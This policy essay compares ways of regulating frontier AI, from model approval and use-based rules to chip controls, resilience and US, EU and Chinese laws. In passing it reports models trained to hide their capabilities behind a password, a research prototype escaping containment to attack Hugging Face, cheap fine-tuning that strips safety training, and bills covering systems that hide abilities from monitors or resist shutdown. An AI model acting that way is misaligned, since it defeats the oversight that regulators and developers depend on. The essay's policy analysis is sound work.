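Aircraft certification is a useful precedent because it already covers software. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes the standard for flight software, DO-178, which requires developers to document and trace every stage of the work. So a government can require proof that a program is safe, at least when the program runs a dangerous machine. But the method checks code against fixed requirements, and a model's weights contain no lines of code to trace to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that aviation certifiers acknowledge that their frameworks break down for AI systems. It argues that regulators could still borrow aviation's documentation rules, such as requiring developers to state the conditions in which a safety claim holds.

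Regulators of older technologies can also put numbers on risk. Salvador cites the FAA's limit for commercial space launches, which allows an expected 0.0001 casualties from the main hazards of a launch. Nobody can confidently calculate such a figure for a frontier model. The FDA relies on statistics from large trials and a century of records of harm from drugs. Frontier AI has no comparable history, and its worst predicted harms have never happened. A regulator could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but it would then rely more on judgement, which companies could challenge as arbitrary.

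The drug comparison has further problems. A trial can copy a drug's intended use fairly well because a drug is a fixed substance that doctors prescribe for particular conditions, but a frontier model has countless uses, and its developer may alter it by fine-tuning after the tests. Salvador would have the developer repeat many tests after such a change. Drugs also typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, according to Amodei, who urges the FDA to speed up in the same essay. A newer model usually overtakes a frontier model within a year, so a test that took as long as a drug trial would amount to a ban.

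Approval also depends on honest evidence. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with devices that cut their emissions only during laboratory tests, and Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion in a fraud case over the certification of its 737 MAX aircraft. Deceiving regulators could be easier with an AI model. Researchers have shown that a developer can train one to seem less capable than it is until someone enters a password. Even regulators with full access to the model could have trouble detecting this, because they cannot interpret the weights.

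Salvador favours approval but rates several of these problems as "deep", meaning that his scheme will not work without much more research. They include writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them. The nuclear comparison avoids part of this difficulty because it covers the place where the dangerous work happens as well as the product. Mark and Scher see a parallel in requiring developers to isolate powerful models from outside networks and protect their weights from theft. But a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied and run on any suitable computers.

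### Approval before internal use

The July intrusion is weaker evidence for controls on release than it first appears. It was a containment failure inside OpenAI's own research operation, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a rule about releases would not have applied. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how companies deploy and contain them. An approval law could even add to the danger, because officials would need measurements of each model's hacking ability, and that would require more tests like the one that went wrong.

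Supporters reply that approval could begin earlier. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had already suggested licences for both development and deployment, because companies use models internally before release and thieves can steal them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that nuclear inspectors work on site and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing starts. AI rules, by contrast, mostly take effect when a company offers a model to outsiders. Kwon and Casper trace this to lawmakers' assumption, taken from ordinary product regulation, that the danger begins when customers get the product. Yet a company's internal models often have fewer safeguards than the public versions and more access to its systems. Some can run code on its servers or start training new models.

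The Senate letter asks for examination before both internal and external deployment. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on any internal model substantially riskier than those they offer to customers, but its section on blocking models does not say whether it covers internal use.

Requiring approval for models used only inside companies would be hard to enforce. Outsiders can test a public model, complain about it and write about it, but a regulator might not know that an internal one exists. Developers also change internal models continually, without numbered versions that an inspector could use to decide when to look again, and the line between researching a model and using it is unclear. Salvador considers secret internal use one of the deep problems. He would look for the large training runs that such models need, and protect employees who report violations. A Volkswagen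 employee, acting against orders, was the first to tell regulators about the company's devices.

An official who had inspected OpenAI's test environment in advance might still have missed the way out, which depended on an unreported software flaw, but could have insisted on closer monitoring. OpenAI said afterwards that it needed better monitoring during internal tests and that it had accepted slower research in return for stricter controls. A rule on internal use would impose a similar delay on every frontier developer, including those that had not had an accident.

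## The case for regulating developers or uses instead of models

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously do not want officials to approve each model. Some would punish the people who misuse AI. Others would regulate the companies that develop it, put controls into the chips that run it, or better protect the places an attacker might target. To compare these four positions, suppose that a small group downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and uses it to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. Because the group runs the model on its own computers, no provider can see its requests or cut off its access.

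### Punishing harmful uses

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who injures a person with a hammer, but lawmakers do not write separate rules on how to make hammers. He says governments treated the internet the same way, leaving the protocols that carry web pages and email unregulated and holding people and companies responsible for how they used them. In his view, most of the necessary law already exists, since statutes on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade make no exception for AI. Prosecutors may need training and money more than new offences.

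His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), turns this into a proposal for Congress in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Congress would state explicitly that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and competition law apply when someone uses AI, and the Justice Department would look for gaps. A person who used AI to commit fraud would be charged with fraud, and a company whose AI tool discriminated against job applicants would be liable under civil rights law.

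The US ban on fake product reviews already works this way. The Federal Trade Commission does not pursue the developers of models that may have written the reviews. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* defends that choice on the grounds that a spammer and a genuine customer may ask a model for the same help, and the model cannot check whether either has used the product. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls regulating development "a bank shot", a billiards term for a shot that bounces off the cushion before reaching its target.

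Use-based regulation works best on harms like these, which leave a victim who can complain and an offender investigators can often find. The firm does not rely on punishment alone. In its roadmap, it accepts a duty to disclose basic facts about a model, such as who built it and what it is for, and suggests that a federal office could test models for abilities that threaten national security, though it mentions no power to stop a release. In the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and his colleagues prefer rules on use until people understand AI's marginal risks better, so new evidence could in principle change their minds.

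Some use-based laws also impose duties before anyone has done harm, and Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to these. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. Bills in at least a dozen states used the same framework. HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems whose decisions could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that it might have covered the algorithm that chooses who sees a job advertisement on social media. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with a small business, which by their own account the bill would have exempted, but a larger employer would still have had the problem they describe.

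A law that requires paperwork from companies that use AI binds far more companies than a rule on a few frontier models. Some may avoid AI to escape the paperwork, and developers would then lose customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore think that rules on use can be more onerous than rules on models, even for developers, whom rules on use are supposed to spare. This objection is weak against ordinary prosecution for fraud, which requires no paperwork from honest users.

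Rules on use also require lawmakers to foresee the uses. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that nobody could count all the applications of a tool like ChatGPT, and that some of the more extreme risks come from the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model might deceive or blackmail its own user. A rule on users would make little sense in that case, because the user would be the victim.

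The hospital attack is already a crime, so use-based regulation would add little to the law. Punishing the attackers requires finding them, but they may live abroad, and no company kept a record of their use of the model. Attackers who expect to escape have little reason to fear punishment. A conviction would not undo the harm to patients whose treatment the attack delayed, and a small group probably could not afford to compensate them. Gomes makes a similar point about liability law, which gives companies a reason to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), proposed regulating the use of AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. That would govern the hospital's own AI systems, not the attackers' model.

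Criminal law also fails to deter many burglars, and societies tolerate this partly because one burglar can do only limited damage. Failure to deter is a more serious objection when the possible harm is greater. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) argues that an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill, might not be obvious until it was too late to respond. In its roadmap, a16z concedes that AI lets people with minimal technical skill mount sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, but argues that AI adds no risk overall because defenders gain from it too. That holds only where defenders use the new tools, and a hospital may have neither the staff nor the money to do so.

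### Regulating the company

In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could combine spending with a test of model size, as Anthropic's framework does. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and employment law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

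One argument against regulating individual models is that products now combine several models with other software. For example, a developer might have one model that can act skilfully on its own but lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Together they could be dangerous in a way that neither is alone. Similarly, a hundred small models working in parallel could be as dangerous as one large model, even if each fell below any compute threshold.

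It is also hard to say what counts as a new model, so a law that imposes duties for each new model must specify how much a model has to change to count as one. A law could instead apply only to models with known dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A regulator can sensibly approve a drug itself, because its manufacturer can rarely do anything to make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. Regulators supervise banks because a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a widely used AI system closer to the bank's product, because new attacks keep appearing and its safety depends on constant monitoring. A related argument against one-off certification, made in a Fortune article (2026), is that no certifier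 can predict what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet.

The duties could be light or heavy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among them. A light law would require a developer to report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. The developer would also report major decisions made between those regular reports, even if it did not call them new model releases. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reported to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. Under the heaviest rules, government inspectors would watch developers as closely as they watch nuclear plants.

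Entity-based regulation therefore determines whom a law covers but not how strict it is. A law that applied only to the largest developers could still require them to seek approval for every release. It would then be a version of the approval scheme with a better definition of who must apply.

The approach helps most with dangers inside the largest companies. The reporting duty would have covered the unreleased prototype that took part in July's intrusion into Hugging Face, and it would not depend on numbered versions. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the intrusion.

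It does much less for the hospital. If one of the largest American developers had published the model, the law could have required it to test the model's hacking ability first. The law would have imposed no duty on a developer that spent less than the limit, or on a Chinese company outside its reach. Either way, it would not affect a copy already on the group's computers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to dangerous models behind the frontier. They say strict limits on who may possess and use powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. The only measure they consider amply justified in that situation is a huge investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

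### Controls in the chips

Gomes would let model files circulate and put the controls in hardware, because nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file. He draws on the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design, which adds a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor to an AI chip. The added processor could certify that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing the model or its data.

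Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only as authorised copies on chips that had proved their compliance. Chips would also report to a licensing authority at regular intervals, and a chip that missed its deadline would lose some abilities but not shut down at once. A computer without an internet connection could use a licence that its owner renewed periodically. Gomes says these rules do not restrict what anyone may build or how they may deploy it. But the second rule does limit copying, and it is hard to see how a developer could obey it and still release a frontier model for anyone to download.

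A power to disable chips is open to abuse. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use it to shut down inconvenient research or favour particular companies, and that even allied countries might avoid chips that a foreign government could turn off. He proposes four safeguards:

- No single government, manufacturer or regulator could restrict chips alone. Several parties would have to sign the command, as several people must agree before anyone can activate certain nuclear weapons.
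- Every licence, check and enforcement action would go into a tamper-evident log that independent auditors could inspect.
- The rules would expire unless the authorities renewed them.
- Civil society organisations would have formal seats in the oversight system, with access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions before an independent review body.

These safeguards would make abuse harder, but the first depends on cooperation among governments that currently restrict one another's access to chips. Requiring several governments to agree could also delay an emergency response.

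The scheme is best suited to large operations, such as a secret training run or thousands of copies of a model working at once, because these need many advanced chips. It would probably miss the hospital attackers. Chips already in use would keep working for years with few or no controls, and Gomes notes that people can run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware. He also cites researchers who compromised a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Gomes uses this result to criticise laws that rely on compute thresholds, but his first rule also has one and would miss the same kind of fine-tuning unless the limit were extremely low.

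### Strengthening the targets

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University make the argument more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open models soon catch up with closed ones. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to restrict open models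 and even access to hosted ones, and a single cheaper training method could still defeat the effort. Gomes would answer that chips are the bottleneck, but his argument is weakest for small models that run on ordinary computers, which are the ones the hospital attackers use.

Their main precedent is computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms began causing billions of dollars of damage, governments did not restrict access to the internet. Software makers paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have also been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

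This precedent applies better to a software company than to a hospital, which may have few engineers to run such tools or repair what they find. The older tools also found flaws without carrying out the rest of an attack, whereas the model in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case carried out most of the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They list hospitals among the places that will be at real risk.

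To protect the hospital, they would use AI to test its network for weaknesses before an attacker did, and pay security experts to report flaws in systems like the hospital's. The hospital would also need a way to keep treating patients without its computers. *Resilience for a Digital Age* (2025) gives returning to manual controls as an example of how to recover from a disruption. These measures would help no matter who developed the attackers' model, and even if the attackers used no AI. This is the only one of the four approaches that would protect the hospital directly.

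But the protection has to arrive in time. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) described how attackers with AI could exploit systems while hospitals and utilities raced to patch newly found flaws. Essential services may also be adding weaknesses by adopting AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting it faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

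Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, but they object to making delay the main defence because it might last only a few months. Yet a few months could be enough for a hospital to install an urgent fix, so the value of controlling models depends partly on how well defenders use the delay.

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. Hospitals, schools and taxpayers would pay instead, and some supporters of model controls would say that the companies profiting from the technology should contribute. Resilience also requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the federal government does badly. When they wrote their essay, one recent effort to improve coordination on cyber risks was still only a letter from members of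 Congress.

More private money is now available. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But the more than 50 experts who contributed to the article disagreed about what the term means. A backup team took it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent had damaged it, and a governance team took it to mean having proof for regulators. Money for resilience could easily go to projects that do nothing for a hospital under attack.

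Resilience can help a hospital restore its records from backups, but it offers least against irreversible harm, such as deaths from an engineered pandemic. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan rely more on prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking who obtains dangerous substances. These measures do not restrict AI models, but they still control access to materials, and an attacker could evade them by finding a supplier that does not apply them.

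## What current laws and proposals would let a government do

Few laws or bills so far follow Salvador's approval model, in which a developer must satisfy an agency before training or releasing an AI model. Most require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report accidents. Some American bills would add an emergency order, which would let an official stop a model that poses an imminent danger, but developers could release other models without approval. China comes closest to licensing, because a company there must file a chatbot or similar service with the regulator before launching it. The table compares ten instruments and gives their status in early December 2026.

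| Instrument and status | Trigger | Who decides | Power over the model | Court review | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023; revoked January 2025 | Training compute | Commerce Department | None; developers had to report | No special route | Developers had to report who held the weights |
| California's SB 1047; vetoed September 2024 | Training compute and cost | The developer first, then the state attorney general | Ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk | State courts | Covered, but the shutdown duty ended with copies the developer controlled |
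| California's SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Training compute, with extra duties above a revenue limit | State attorney general, for violations | None; disclosure and fines | State courts | Same duties as for hosted models |
| New York's RAISE Act; applies from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | State attorney general, for violations | None; disclosure and fines | State courts | Same duties as for hosted models |
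| EU AI Act; enforcement powers since August 2026 | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall | EU courts | Covered, with less paperwork for lower-risk models |
| China's generative AI measures; in force since August 2023 | A public service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Filing before launch; suspension afterwards | No special route | Rules apply to the service, not the file |
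| Executive Order 14409 and the White House framework; voluntary | Hacking ability on a classified test | Director of the National Security Agency | None; early access for up to 30 days | None | Excluded |
| White House accord; signed September 2026, voluntary | Signature | The companies and their boards | None | None | No distinction |
| FRONTIER Act; in House committees | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Binds the developer, not strangers who hold copies |
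| AI Kill Switch Act; in House committee | An incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slow, restrict or shut down | Federal appeals court in Washington | Covers hosted access only |

### Two earlier attempts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training models above a compute threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their safety test results and how they protected the weights. The order gave officials no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. It was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

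California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have judged that risk themselves and would not have needed an agency's approval to release a model, though the state attorney general could have sued them afterwards. The bill would therefore have imposed legal duties without creating a licensing scheme, although many critics treated it as one.

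Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialised models might be as dangerous. He did not say that the state should not regulate models, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law with a similar threshold for which models it covers.

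### Laws on the books

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not let California block a release, so a developer whose own framework allowed a risky release could go ahead if it described the risks honestly.

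New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed that June would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed to replace that ban with duties modelled on California's, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names Illinois's SB 315 as a third state law of the same kind.

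Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first evaluate the model, and may demand access to it through an API or to its source code. It can also open a dialogue with the provider, which may settle the matter by making commitments. A provider that refuses a required measure faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's courts can review the fine.

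The EU AI Act's duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Providers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model. The act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A recall would work on a hosted model, but once a model's weights are published, the Commission could do little more than make the developer take down its own download page.

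China's measures apply to services that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider tests its training data and the model's answers against a national standard, and local officials run their own tests before the service can launch. Companies that build on a model someone else has already filed follow a simpler registration process.

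Filing works much like a licence, but it is a poor example of the safety approval that Amodei and Salvador want. Much of the testing concerns forbidden political content and other illegal answers, so a model could pass while being very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt research and internal use that does not reach the public. A company that only posts weights for download is in a different position from one that runs a chatbot, which helps explain why China has both strict control of services and a large open-weight industry.

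### Voluntary testing in Washington

Trump issued an order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials design a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners. The order states that this scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

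The White House worked out the details with industry in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30 days, the government would limit which of its employees could use a model, keep it in a high-security environment and log every access. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models close to their public release, so the framework does little about the risks of earlier prototypes inside a laboratory.

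The framework does not cover open-weight models. Axios found that this exclusion applies to every open model, American ones included, and that the framework disclaims any restriction on them after release. Reports of the decision emphasised the exemption for Chinese models; according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would not be tested.

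The reason is practical. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that a company such as OpenAI controls its weights, its interfaces and the date of release, so the government can test early. A programme that depends on cooperation also has little to offer a developer in a rival country. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to two leading Chinese models. American officials can still download and test such a model, but they lose the month in which they could have warned hospitals or software makers before everyone else had it.

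The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told industry they were considering whether to add open-weight models. Outsiders would find it hard to judge such a change, because CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. Keeping the test questions secret makes some sense, since they would help hackers and let developers train for them, but there is less reason to withhold the definitions and procedures, which companies need to know whether the framework applies to them.

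Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the voluntary approach at a conference that August, saying a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a good argument against writing technical tests into a statute but a weaker one against compulsory testing, because Congress could require developers to submit models and let officials update the tests, as they already do with the classified test.

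On 29 September, the White House added a one-page accord with six technology companies. Each promised internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to make sure it fixed any problems, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord gives the government no power over any model. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a step away from the closer scrutiny that his June order began.

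Voluntary promises can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and Baker Botts notes that the agency has opened an investigation into several AI developers after the summer's hacking incidents. The White House has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which is considering whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Consumer protection enforcement and liability would both apply after the harm, as use-based regulation does.

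### Emergency powers in two House bills

On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed American bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It divides developers into three tiers by training compute, revenue and spending. All developers in these tiers would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year and register with the department. The very largest would have to retain an independent verification organisation to assess their precautions at least every six months.

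Under the bill, a large developer could not build or release a frontier model without a current registration. To register, it would list names, addresses and owners and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing. Verifiers, by contrast, would need a licence. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and the test is loose enough that two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the industry, and it could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

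A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The order could stop a model entirely or only for certain users or purposes, and it could cover a model that a company uses only internally.

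Before the Secretary serves a provisional order, the developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. If the order is served on 1 March, the developer can request a hearing by 11 March. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide and bears the burden of showing adequate evidence. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, but before then the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.

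Until the final order, courts could hear only claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the danger was real. The judge could then overturn the order only for serious defects, such as arbitrary reasoning. Supporters can argue that judges lack the expertise to assess a biological or hacking risk quickly. But six weeks is a long time in this market, and a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could do much of the damage before losing in court.

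The bill would also limit abuse by making this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. However, an official who cited a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, could argue that the limit did not apply. The Commerce Department had used export law in this way against Anthropic in June.

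The bill treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial change that requires a new report. An emergency order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models distilled from it. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so anyone else who had downloaded the weights would be free to keep using them. An order is therefore most useful before release, when an official may not yet have evidence of an imminent danger.

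The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require large providers to keep the technical ability to stop a system, shut it down or cut off particular users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after a "covered incident". These include incidents involving at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, as well as some that require no damage, such as a system hiding one of its abilities from a monitoring mechanism or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down.

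A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered, and defying it could cost the company $20 million a day. The bill would let a company go to court sooner than the FRONTIER Act would, but the government could act only after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let it act on a risk.

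The two bills would also have treated OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face differently. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the bill excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside such a test and used a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test no longer counted as red-teaming once the models had reached the internet. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but Commerce could not have ordered a shutdown without evidence that much greater harm was imminent.

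A developer that only publishes weights would fall outside the Kill Switch Act, which covers systems available through an interface or hosted service. A company that sold access to someone else's open model could be covered if it earned enough from doing so. The Secretary would have to revise these definitions every year, considering among other factors how developers make weights available, so later rules might cover more.

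### Disagreement in the Senate

Senators have argued mostly about who should run the tests and what should happen after a bad result. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a bill in July that sets its threshold by capability instead of compute. It covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests. The NSA could use the results to advise software makers about flaws, but the makers would decide whether to act. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this a mandatory checkpoint "without a formal licensing regime".

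Warner also wanted the government to have access to a model for 45 days before its release. Opponents in the Senate blocked that bill on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. Trump's order already allows for 30 days, so the bill would add only about two weeks. The more important difference is that the bill would make access compulsory, so a company could not skip the test when a competitor was about to release a model.

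Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, they were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a provision that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

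Such a power would come closer to approval than anything in the FRONTIER Act, since officials could act against a release itself, perhaps without an emergency. But the negotiators published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election.

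Two bills would give the government the most power over AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would create an Energy Department evaluation programme that developers of advanced AI systems must join before deploying them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

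The Sanders and Casar bill would go further than licensing, because developers would have nobody to apply to for permission during the pause. What it covered would depend largely on its definition of superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Frontier models already help with AI research, and some have broken into secured systems. If a model had to meet only some of the criteria, the ban could cover products that companies already sell.

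Anthropic's draft bill would give officials less power than the Senate negotiators had discussed. In October, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It is also narrower than Anthropic's June framework, which would let an agency act on reporting failures too. The draft requires the government to go to court before it can block a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act court review comes after the order. This would better protect companies from mistaken or vindictive officials, but the government would have to find evidence that could persuade a court while the danger was growing.

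### Whether state laws survive

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. This matters because the only binding US laws on frontier models are state laws. Trump's December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy (Federal Register, 2025) told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state statute, as Lieu's office said the next day, though Lieu accepts that a reasonable federal standard could replace state rules. The White House (2026) later sent Congress a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress has not enacted.

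Obernolte and Trahan first proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years, in their June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no time limit but is narrower. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. They also could not require developers to obtain approval for those risks before releasing a model, which would rule out state licensing of the kind the bill's sponsors chose not to create. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws on fraud or civil rights.

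Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. So far, the state rules for frontier developers are fairly similar because New York copied much of California's law. The argument therefore applies more to future laws than present ones. Developers cannot easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state could set the rule for the whole country, and California or New York might restore the ban on unreasonable risks that each has considered. Supporters of state laws see that possibility as the reason to keep them, especially while Congress has passed nothing.

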